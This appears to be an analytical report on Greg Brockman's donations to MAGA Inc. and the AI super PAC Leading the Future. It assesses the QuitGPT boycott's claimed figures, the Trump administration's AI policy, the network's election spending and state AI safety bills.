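QuitGPT asks users to leave ChatGPT, cancel paid subscriptions or spread the word, Futurism reported. It also objects to ICE's use of a ChatGPT-powered tool in recruitment. It wants OpenAI's executives to commit to ending all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and it wants the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers told Psst.org that they would continue until someone had verified that OpenAI had met these demands. They say they are not against AI.

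#### What the 700,000 figure counts

In February 2026 the campaign claimed more than 700,000 supporters. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) describes them as ChatGPT subscribers who had pledged to cancel, but other accounts make this very unlikely. TechRadar reported only about 17,000 sign-ups early in the campaign.

The organisers' later totals combine several kinds of action. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports a claim of 1.5 million, which covered people who had cancelled, shared boycott messages or registered on the website. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* describes a claim of 2.5 million in similar terms. By June the campaign claimed four million on its site, based on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

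If the organisers used the same method in February, the 700,000 combined signatures, social media shares and estimates from app data. Anyone who both signed and shared could be counted more than once, and some people who shared a post may never have used ChatGPT.

The organisers' own estimate of cancellations is much lower. They told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined the campaign and that it had directly caused over 200,000 subscription cancellations, equal to about 4% of the number who joined. Psst.org's introduction to the same interview wrongly credits the campaign with more than four million cancellations. OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers and 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic analysis of AI markets. If the organisers' estimate is right, OpenAI lost about 0.4% of its subscribers to the boycott.

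They also estimated that these cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, which is $7,500 per lost subscription. Psst.org did not verify either figure.

#### Independent data on ChatGPT use

Outside measurements show a sharp reaction against ChatGPT, but it followed a different event, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon dropped OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on military use of its AI model Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses data from the research firm Sensor Tower to show that US uninstalls of the app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. The organisers' figure of almost 600% is about twice as high.

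QuitGPT was campaigning over the donation before the deal, but Lee found that ChatGPT's US downloads still grew by an average of 2% a day in the 30 days to 27 February. They then fell 13% on 28 February. Any loss of users over the donation alone was too small to reverse the earlier growth.

The donation may still have contributed to the later reaction. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that people on social media cited Brockman's $25 million among their reasons for leaving ChatGPT. The app data cannot separate anger about the donation from anger about the Pentagon.

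The reaction lasted beyond the first weekend. According to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), uninstalls were up 413% from a year earlier in March and 132% in April. These comparisons overstate the reaction if the app had more users than it did a year earlier.

ChatGPT was also losing market share before anyone organised a boycott. Its share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, Fortune (2026) reported. Its share of daily US users of the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025, the month before the gifts, to 42% in February 2026, according to *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) by the app analytics firm Apptopia. Google's Gemini gained the most. Apptopia attributed Claude's rise largely to product improvements and advertising, and found that ChatGPT still lost a smaller proportion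 of its users than any competitor. In its next monthly brief, Apptopia put ChatGPT's share at 38.7% in March and attributed the continued decline to competition.

QuitGPT cites a fall in ChatGPT's market share, from 87% to 65% over a year, as evidence of the boycott's effect, according to Everything-PR. Competition better explains most of the decline, given the timing in the other data. ChatGPT probably lost some users to the boycott, but no published measurement shows how many left because of Brockman's gift.

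### Working against the mission

Critics of Leading the Future accept Brockman's aim of making AI benefit everyone but argue that his donations undermine it. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, accuses the super PAC of spending millions to block the strongest AI safety measures and keep candidates who favour them out of Congress. Yildirim reported that the super PAC has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on data centres, including construction moratoriums.

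QuitGPT's organisers took up this objection in a second campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, which asks politicians to refuse Leading the Future's support. More than 50 organisations have joined, including the climate group Sunrise Movement and the progressive network Indivisible. Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan have signed the pledge. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, said the campaign would help ensure that AI benefits Americans broadly and "not just a handful of elites", almost the same words Brockman uses to defend his donations.

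Brockman's own view of AI's importance strengthens the argument, since mistakes with so powerful a technology could do great harm. That harm would also reach people who never use ChatGPT and have no say in how OpenAI tests its models. Competition pushes companies to release products quickly, so a careful company may fall behind a careless one unless the law binds both. On this view, AI needs safety rules if it is to benefit everyone, and paying to defeat supporters of those rules sets the mission back.

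State laws matter to this argument because Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI. California's Frontier AI Transparency Act (SB 53) is one example. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was a central figure behind it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. Encode also opposes federal preemption, which could remove such laws before Congress replaced them.

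OpenAI's public position makes the gift harder to defend. In June 2026 the company endorsed "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" and "strong safety standards". If its president shares those views, critics can fairly ask why he funded a group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules.

Brockman has called for responsible development and said he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending. According to a statement quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the group's two leaders alone decide on its candidates, policies and operations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that the Brockmans had not donated to or been involved with Build American AI, the group's nonprofit affiliate.

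The best reply to these critics goes further than anything Brockman has said in the published quotations. A rule meant to improve safety can still do more harm than good, for example by delaying medical tools that would have helped people sooner, or by burdening small companies with paperwork that only large ones can afford. Fifty different state laws could also be worse than one national standard. A donor who believed all this could oppose the strictest proposals out of concern for the public.

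How well this works depends on whether Leading the Future supports any binding safety rules. One would expect a group that wanted better rules to back some. The statement about who makes Leading the Future's decisions distances Brockman from particular attacks on candidates, but it also means he had no way to make sure his money served responsible development as well as growth.

### The facts in dispute

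Some of the disagreement is about values, but critics and defenders also differ on several questions of fact:

- Did the Trump administration give Brockman or OpenAI access or policies that they would not otherwise have received?
- Has MAGA Inc. helped politicians because they support AI, or only because they support Trump?
- Has Leading the Future opposed badly designed rules in particular, or almost any binding rule on AI companies?
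- Did OpenAI have a part in the gifts, or did the couple act alone?

The answers matter most to the charges about favour and safety rules. They matter less to the objection about funding Trump, because two people could agree on everything MAGA Inc. did with the money and still disagree about whether good AI policy justified funding him.

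## Whether the MAGA Inc. gift fits a non-partisan aim

Brockman denies a partisan motive. Whether the gift to MAGA Inc. bears him out depends on which of three claims is in dispute:

- The motive was non-partisan: the couple gave because of AI, and would have done the same for a Democratic president with the same AI policy.
- The effect was non-partisan: the money helped politicians of both parties, or promoted AI without favouring either.
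- The gift bought something: Trump or his officials gave the couple or OpenAI access or policies in return.

Any of these can be true without the others. A donor who cares only about AI may end up paying for advertisements against Democrats. A donor with no party loyalty could also be buying favour, since businesses that need something from the government often give to whoever is in power. Proof of a bargain would weaken Brockman's claim to be acting for a mission, but it would support his claim that he is not a Republican partisan.

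### The missing Democratic gift

One test of the couple's motive is how they treated Democrats. No published account records a gift from them to a Democratic committee of close to this size. Gizmodo's article on the 2025 contributions of OpenAI's leaders mentions only MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future as recipients of the Brockmans' money, though it is not a complete donation record. Brockman's earlier gifts to both parties were tiny by comparison.

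Brockman's $25 million for Leading the Future comes closest to balancing the MAGA Inc. gift, because the group backs some Democrats, though only those who share its view of AI.

The imbalance is weaker evidence of partisanship than it seems. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress when the couple gave, and a single-issue donor has good reason to court whoever makes policy. By that logic, Brockman might have courted Joe Biden a few years earlier, but he made no large gift then. But Biden's officials were writing reporting rules that OpenAI opposed, so a donor who wanted light regulation had no AI-related reason to reward them. The record fits a donor who cares only about AI as well as it fits a recent convert to Trump. A large gift to a future Democratic president with a similar AI policy would help to tell these explanations apart.

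### How MAGA Inc. spent its money

By 29 November 2026, MAGA Inc. had reported $44.1 million in outside spending on that year's House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics. It spent $34.5 million opposing Democrats, $9.6 million supporting Republicans, and nothing to help a Democrat or defeat a Republican. The table shows the nine candidates who accounted for the most spending.

| Candidate | Race | MAGA Inc.'s spending | Result |
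|---|---|---|---|
| James Talarico (D) | Senate, Texas | $30.1 million against | Won |
| Ken Paxton (R) | Senate, Texas | $7.5 million for | Lost |
| Aftyn Behn (D) | House, Tennessee 7th | $846,000 against | Lost |
| Matt Van Epps (R) | House, Tennessee 7th | $844,000 for | Won |
| Darline Graham (R) | Senate, South Carolina | $828,000 for | Lost |
| Abdul El-Sayed (D) | Senate, Michigan | $354,000 against | Won |
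| Sherrod Brown (D) | Senate, Ohio | $240,000 against | Won |
| Don Davis (D) | House, North Carolina 1st | $200,000 against | Won |
| Josh Turek (D) | Senate, Iowa | $192,000 against | Won |

PaidForPolitics compiles its figures from the committee's FEC filings. No second published tally confirms the totals, but reporting from Texas supports the largest item. *MAGA Inc. to spend $10 million in Texas Senate race* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, described the $10 million purchase as the committee's first significant spending in a major general-election contest. Birenbaum's *Trump's PAC spending $10 million for Paxton in Texas* (2026) also called it the first general-election buy by Trump's political operation. Both articles appeared on 5 September, almost a year after the Brockmans gave. Trump had vowed to spend "whatever amount of money necessary" to hold the seat,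 and the committee eventually spent $37.6 million on the race, 85% of the tally's total.

Little of it worked. PaidForPolitics calculates that only 1% of the committee's general-election money in decided races went to the winning side.

The filings do not establish whether any of the advertisements mentioned AI, but the choice of candidates suggests that AI did not guide the spending. Both parties were divided over AI in 2026, so a committee that chose candidates by their views on it would very probably have supported at least one Democrat or opposed at least one Republican among the 88 on its list. MAGA Inc. did neither. National Memo's *Fearing Data Center Backlash, Tech Oligarchs Pour Millions Into GOP Campaign* (2026) connects the committee to AI through its donors, some of whom want more data centres. That may explain why they gave, but it is not evidence of how the committee chose its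 targets.

Most of MAGA Inc.'s money does not appear in the tally. The committee had spent $308.9 million by 14 October 2026, and the split between the parties covers only its outside spending on House and Senate races, about a seventh of that total. At least $264.8 million went to other things. Super PACs can pay for staff, polling and advertising that names no candidate, and they can pass money to other political groups. MAGA Inc. also had $164.3 million left in mid-October, part of which it may keep for later elections.

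The Brockmans' gift cannot be matched to particular advertisements because it went into a common pool. The gift made up less than 6% of what the committee raised. Its proportional share of the committee's candidate spending would be about $2.5 million, including nearly $2 million for opposing Democrats.

A defender might answer that electing Republicans was itself a way to get better AI policy. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this, reporting that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. But party is a poor guide to views on AI. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill (The Next Web, 2026), so nearly every Republican senator opposed the ban, which the industry wanted.

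Trump's movement is divided over AI too. In May 2026, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to have the government test and approve powerful AI models before release, according to Fortune (2026). The article also cites polls in which most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs. A donor who strengthens Trump's coalition helps these people as well as the president.

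### The Brockmans' contacts with Trump

Most of the known dates come from two profiles of the Brockmans, by Revolving Door Project and The Information. The table lists these dates alongside the gift.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | The White House invites Brockman to Trump's unveiling of Stargate | Revolving Door Project |
| September 2025 | Brockman and Altman attend a White House meeting of AI executives | Revolving Door Project |
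| **12 September 2025** | **MAGA Inc. receives $25 million from the couple** | News reports on FEC filings |
| Autumn 2025 | The couple attend two White House dinners | The Information |
| November 2025 | The couple attend a state dinner for the Saudi crown prince | Both profiles |
| November 2025 | Brockman "reportedly" travels with Trump to Japan | Revolving Door Project |
| Late 2025 | The couple attend the Kennedy Center Honors, which Trump had revamped | The Information |

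The September meeting was probably Trump's dinner for technology executives on September 4, eight days before the payments. It may also be one of the two dinners that The Information counts. The evidence is weakest for the Japan trip, which the Revolving Door Project reports secondhand and places in November, although Trump was in Japan in late October.

Brockman was welcome at the White House nearly eight months before his donation. As president of one of the companies behind Stargate, he hardly needed to donate to be invited to its launch. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that he was an outsider who bought access.

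The nature of the access changed after September. The January event concerned OpenAI's business, while the later ones were largely social and included Anna Brockman. After the state dinner, the couple posted photographs of themselves with Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. MAGA Inc. already knew about their donation, though it was not yet public.

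Even so, about fifty US executives attended the Saudi dinner, and leading a company the size of OpenAI may have been enough to get an invitation. A better test would compare the Brockmans with executives of similar rank who gave nothing. If those executives received as many invitations, the gift probably made little difference.

MAGA Inc. has offered donors time with Trump. Christensen (2025), writing for the news site Florida Bulldog, cites a WIRED report that business leaders could have a private dinner with him at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, for $5 million, or join a group dinner for $1 million. The Brockmans gave five times the price of a private dinner. But neither profile mentions a visit to Mar-a-Lago, and nobody has reported that the couple bought one of these dinners.

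According to The Independent, Paul Walczak's mother attended a Mar-a-Lago fundraiser and reportedly spoke to Trump directly before he pardoned her son. Officials have denied that donations affect their decisions. When the Justice Department settled a case involving another donor to MAGA Inc., a spokeswoman said no donation to the committee had influenced the settlement.

Presidents of both parties have rewarded donors with access. According to Fortune (2026), Bill Clinton hosted 938 top donors and supporters at the White House between 1993 and 1996. This precedent makes it likely that a $25 million gift brings access, but it does not show that the gift changes policy.

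### AI policy before the gift

Trump had taken the industry's side on AI well before September 2025. Before the 2024 election, he criticised Biden's AI rules as heavy-handed. On his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. The repeal halted those requirements immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*.

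Later that January he ordered officials, including Sacks, to write a new AI action plan within 180 days, Roll Call (2025) reported. Before they published it in July, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) traces the attempt to budget negotiations in May and says it failed after the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. The action plan revived the idea in another form, according to The Verge's *Trump is bringing back the AI law moratorium*.

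By the time the Brockmans gave, the administration had therefore scrapped federal safety reporting, published a plan for faster AI development and started looking for ways around state laws. But others in the AI industry had already given to Trump, so the timing does not rule out that industry money influenced these policies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI companies and investors began giving to his incoming administration in late 2024 and got clear "returns" in influence over policy. If so, the Brockmans joined an existing exchange of donations for influence.

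### AI policy after the gift

The first big decision after the gift favored the industry. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and refer them to a new litigation task force at the Justice Department, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Commerce also had to write rules that could deny broadband money to states with certain AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules.

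The administration also pressured individual states. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required leading AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. A House committee passed it unanimously, but the White House intervened on 12 February 2026 and killed it, The Next Web reported. The wider campaign had limited success. Six months after the December order, Fortune (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

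Federal policy then moved away from deregulation. Sacks left in late March, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over much of his role. Tech Brew describes both as more concerned with security than Sacks, and says powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI probably forced the change.

A May draft of the June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews would have given federal agencies up to 90 days before a model's release to look for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses that hackers might exploit. According to The Decoder, Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks, by then a former adviser, warned him that reviews could slow development. The version he signed in June cut the review period to 30 days.

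The episode is the best-documented case of industry figures changing Trump's mind on AI, and The Decoder does not name Brockman among them. Musk had given MAGA Inc. $5 million in June 2025, a fifth of what the Brockmans gave three months later. Donation size evidently did not decide who spoke to the president that night, although Brockman or OpenAI could have made the same case through other channels.

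The shorter window was a concession to the industry, but the administration was moving towards more oversight overall. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that by June the administration was negotiating with Anthropic over export controls on its latest models. That month, Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) cited a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now thought his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

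In September Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", then on the 29th signed a safety accord with leading AI executives. By October his officials were using an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for AI models, although the June order had disclaimed any power to require licences.

If the Brockmans donated to get lasting deregulation, they did not get it. But this doesn't refute the charge of favour-seeking, because donors can seek favours without getting them, and the rules might have been stricter still without the industry's donations. The turn to case-by-case decisions may even have made the president's goodwill towards a company's leaders more valuable. Axios reported that companies without clear rules to follow had to deal with personalities and politics as much as with policy.

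OpenAI did receive more specific support in September 2026, when the Justice Department took its side in a copyright dispute with The New York Times, Lau and colleagues reported. A decision that helps one company suggests a link to the gift more strongly than a general policy does, because it benefits fewer firms that gave nothing. Still, the department acted a year after the gift, and an administration that wanted AI companies to grow had reasons apart from the gift to back OpenAI's argument.

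### The Lever's investigation

In September 2026, the investigative news outlet The Lever made the most direct attempt to connect the gift to a decision. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) quotes Freddy Brewster's investigation and summarises its timeline, in which the Brockmans figure prominently.

The investigation concerns a rule that the Biden administration proposed on 11 September 2024. It would have required AI companies to report regularly to the federal government on their work. Officials said the rule was needed to prevent "dangerous accidents" that could injure or kill people. *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* (Rashid, 2026), a second account of The Lever's findings, reports that OpenAI was among the companies that objected.

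Brewster discusses the rule's withdrawal alongside a series of donations to MAGA Inc. in 2025. Raw Story lists $5 million from Altman's company Tools for Humanity in January, $9 million from Andreessen and Horowitz in March, $5 million from Musk in June and $25 million from the Brockmans in September. The Brockmans gave more than half of that $44 million. The administration formally withdrew the rule from the federal regulatory agenda less than three months after their gift.

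The Lever's case is strongest when it describes the industry's conduct. The companies had a clear interest in stopping this rule and pressed officials to drop it, and people connected with them gave large sums to the president's super PAC while the rule was pending. Brewster also contrasts their campaign against the rule with their later claims that they had always welcomed federal regulation.

It is much weaker evidence about the Brockmans' gift. Rashid points out that Trump's order of January 2025 had already ended Biden's AI policies, including the reporting rule, although the proposal stayed on the agenda. An agency is unlikely to finish a rule that the president has rejected, so the December withdrawal may have only formalized a decision made almost eleven months earlier. That decision came after the Tools for Humanity donation but nearly eight months before the Brockmans gave anything.

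### Why the dates cannot settle the question

Favourable decisions would often follow gifts even if donations changed nothing, so the sequence alone doesn't show that a gift caused a decision. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, and those politicians keep making decisions the donors like. The administration also made so many decisions about AI that almost any large gift in 2025 would have come shortly before one of them.

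By a rough calculation, the timing adds little evidence of a bargain. Suppose that a bargain would have made a pro-industry decision within three months certain, and that the chance without one was 80%, which seems reasonable given what Trump had done since January. The December decisions then multiply the odds of a bargain by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Someone who had put the probability of a bargain at 20%, or odds of one to four, should raise it to about 24%. If the chance of a pro-industry decision without a bargain had been only 10%, the same evidence would have raised that 20% to about 71%.

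The events before September matter so much in the calculation because they make the later decisions less surprising, and so less informative. But they cannot rule out a continuing relationship in which the administration helps the industry, donors show their gratitude and both sides expect more of the same. Such a relationship needs no promise tied to a particular payment, and its timeline would be much the same as that of ordinary political agreement.

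Better evidence would have to show what people knew and intended:

- Messages between the Brockmans and MAGA Inc.'s fundraisers could show whether anyone discussed access, OpenAI or a pending decision when arranging the gift.
- Commerce Department files could show when officials decided to withdraw the reporting rule. If they did so before 12 September 2025, and before the couple had promised any money, the gift cannot have been the cause.
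- Drafts of the December order, with the comments on them, could reveal whether OpenAI asked for changes and whether officials treated its requests differently from those of companies whose leaders had not donated.
- White House calendars and phone records could show whether the couple's contact with Trump and his senior staff increased after they gave.
- Sacks, Wiles, the fundraisers and the Brockmans could testify under oath about what each side expected.

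Some of this may take years to emerge. Journalists can request the Commerce Department's files under the Freedom of Information Act, but they cannot use it to request a president's own records until at least five years after he leaves office. For Trump, that means 2034 at the earliest if he serves a full term. Congress or a court could demand those records sooner.

Even a documented exchange of money for access might not be illegal. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that to prosecute a campaign contribution as extortion, the government must prove an explicit promise to act in return. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it held that arranging a meeting is not by itself an "official act" under the bribery law. An investigation could therefore find that the Brockmans expected the gift to bring them closer to Trump, and that it did, without finding a crime.

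## Leading the Future and the kind of AI policy it supports

Brockman's gift to Leading the Future should be easier to reconcile with his explanation than his gift to MAGA Inc., but a donor can support AI without making it more likely to benefit everyone. Whether this gift helps do that depends on which rules the group wants, and its 2026 spending is better evidence of those aims than its press releases.

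### How the network works

Two political consultants run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto has worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and is a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that was the model for Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. When they launched the group in August 2025, they planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

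The lead committee raises the money and passes most of it on. Think Big spends on Democratic primaries and candidates, and American Mission supports Republicans. In mid-October 2026, a third super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's election-spending tracker. Build American AI, the nonprofit, runs issue campaigns and organises supporters.

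The lead committee has funded its two party arms equally. It made its first transfers to them in December 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it gave each arm another $5 million and sent $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, Axios reported. In the second quarter, it gave each arm $10 million more, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Citation Needed puts the network's total at $80.8 million, but this seems to count $5 million twice. NOTUS found that $5 million of the $5.5 million listed for Think Big came from the lead committee, so outside donors gave about $75.8 million. The Brockmans gave a third of that, and together with Andreessen Horowitz and its founders they gave 99%.

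In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, which leaves at least $64 million with no named donor. The announced total had grown by only about $15 million since the end of 2025, although Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had paid in $25 million during that time, so the earlier total of $125 million probably included some of their pledge.

### One national framework

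Vlasto and Moffatt want a single set of national rules that would preempt state laws. They accuse their opponents of trying to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation".

Supporters of a single federal AI law argue that AI companies sell the same models in every state, so if each state writes its own rules, a company must either meet all of them or build different versions. They say the strictest large state could end up setting policy for the whole country. They also argue that compliance takes time and money, which is hardest on small companies, and that delay gives China a chance to catch up. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said when Leading the Future launched that bad policy would put America's economic strength and national security at risk.

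These are serious reasons for wanting Congress to write the rules, but they have little bearing on how strict the rules should be. A national law could require every leading company to submit its models for testing, or it could cancel the state laws and replace them with almost nothing.

The group's public statements do not make clear which of these it wants. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Reuters that it seeks a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to the same Reuters report by Rozen (2026), *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. The disagreement is over which constraints are undue, and the group does not name a binding rule it would accept in any of these statements.

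The group's allies give a better idea of its position. When it launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that it would mostly align with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who wanted the private sector to lead. Andreessen Horowitz had supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, and so had OpenAI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The ban would not have replaced the state laws with national safety rules.

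Several of the candidates hold similar views. Andy Barr, a Republican whom the group backed for the Senate in Kentucky, supports a federal law that would block state AI rules. Rozen found that Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state say on their campaign websites that they oppose "heavy-handed" AI regulation.

### Where the money went

Citation Needed counts $37.6 million that the network spent directly on supporting or opposing candidates in 50 House and Senate races.

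| Party | Spent supporting | Spent opposing |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | $10.6 million | $8.2 million, all against Alex Bores |
| Republicans | $18.8 million | $0 |

The network spent about as much on Democratic contests as on Republican ones, but almost half of the Democratic spending went to attacking one candidate. Of the money spent supporting candidates, 64% went to supporting Republicans. The network still gave Democrats substantial support, unlike MAGA Inc., which spent nothing to help them.

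Of the 28 candidates the group had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to compete, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The candidate who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, on whom Think Big spent $1.4 million. In Georgia the group spent $1.1 million on two Republicans who won nominations for safe seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Fox News reported that the group spent $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, all of whom won or reached a runoff.

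A high success rate does not show that the money decided these contests, because the group could choose candidates who were likely to win anyway. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She argues that industry super PACs give fairly small amounts to near-certain winners, both to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their own record.

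Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in races that were not close, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It still had $34 million across its network in late October. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the group and its main rival, Public First, had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how much the public disliked AI.

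The network did badly in the competitive races for which published accounts report its spending. Vote shares are from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Candidate | Race | Network's spending in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | Senate, South Carolina | $5.2 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Aaron Flint (R) | House, Montana 1st | $590,000 | Conceded |
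| Laurie Buckhout (R) | House, North Carolina 1st | $509,000, in the primary | Conceded |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | House, Florida 25th | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

Only about 4% of the money in the table went to a winner. White put the amount for Graham at nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, while Citation Needed gives $5.2 million, probably because the tracker includes later filings. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the support against Graham by nicknaming her "Data Center Darline".

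AI money cut across party lines. In the Florida race, for example, Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, a Democrat, while Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, spent $857,000 on his Republican opponent.

This record fits Brockman's account only in part. He wanted to help politicians who took a risk by speaking up for AI. Candidates in contested primaries may well have needed that help, but a candidate who is certain to win in November takes little risk. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs were running some advertisements that never mentioned AI, including one for Chris Gober, a Republican whom Leading the Future supported. Such advertisements can help elect an ally, but they don't make AI easier to defend in public.

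### The campaign against Alex Bores

The group spent more on defeating Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. OpenAI has said that this law and similar ones in California and Illinois emphasise transparency, public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and accountability for developers that fail to meet their responsibilities.

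Bores had already helped pass a state law, and in Congress he could have voted against overriding it. Attacking him could also warn others, much as Fairshake's attacks on a few opponents had.

Think Big called Bores's legislation "ideological and politically motivated", according to Common Dreams. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to the network and co-founder of the data company Palantir, where Bores once worked, called him a "random legislator" who wanted to "harass and slow us down" and make America lose to China. The negative advertising had cost $5.7 million by the time of the article, and the group's spending against Bores eventually passed $8.1 million.

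Bores had even more AI money on his side. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, Sataua reported, and outside groups of all kinds spent over $40 million on the race, the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Sledge puts the two AI networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that top donors among Brockman's employees at OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

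Public First also has business ties. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which is part of the same network, though it barred the group from spending at least some of that money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. The primary was partly a contest between people connected with two rival companies, so it would be wrong to treat only one side's money as self-interested.

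On 23 June 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic member of the Assembly. The group spent nothing against Lasher. If the aim was to keep supporters of AI safety laws out of Congress, the result achieved almost nothing. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

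The campaign may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that opposes preemption, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is a committed opponent of Leading the Future, and Public First's $15 million must also account for some of the rise. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. When Axios asked for comment, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

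Deterrence is a more plausible purpose, since the attack targeted the law's best-known author and not a co-sponsor in the same race. There is little sign that the deterrence worked. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill in Utah. He openly criticised AI super PACs and then won his state Senate contest on the day Bores lost. Sledge suggests that the backlash over the New York primary made the industry itself less publicly visible.

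In May, a month before the vote, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. He and his wife had made their donations long before then. Their proportional share of the cost of the campaign against Bores was about $2.7 million.

### The Illinois bill and outside audits

Build American AI took a more moderate position in Illinois. Gizmodo reported that on 28 May 2026 the group said on X that it supported a state AI safety bill but objected to a requirement for third-party audits of the most advanced models. The bill was almost certainly SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed by name six days later.

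The nonprofit said audits would be important if done "properly and professionally", but could become "politicized or ineffective" if run by officials who knew too little about AI. This is a reasonable concern, because auditing an advanced model takes rare skills, and many of the people who have them work for the companies that would be audited. A badly designed audit could be expensive and reassure the public without finding anything.

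But the audit requirement is also the part of such a law that depends least on trusting the companies. Reporting rules require a developer to disclose what it has found, whereas an auditor can look for what the developer missed or left out. Someone who thinks state officials lack the expertise could ask for better-qualified auditors or a national body to approve them. Removing the requirement would leave the developer as the main judge of its own safety. The published part of the statement proposes no alternative.

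The network opposes a patchwork of state laws, but similar laws in several large states would amount to a national standard without action by Congress. This may explain why it would support a state bill. Gizmodo describes pursuing such laws as a reported strategy of OpenAI and Anthropic.

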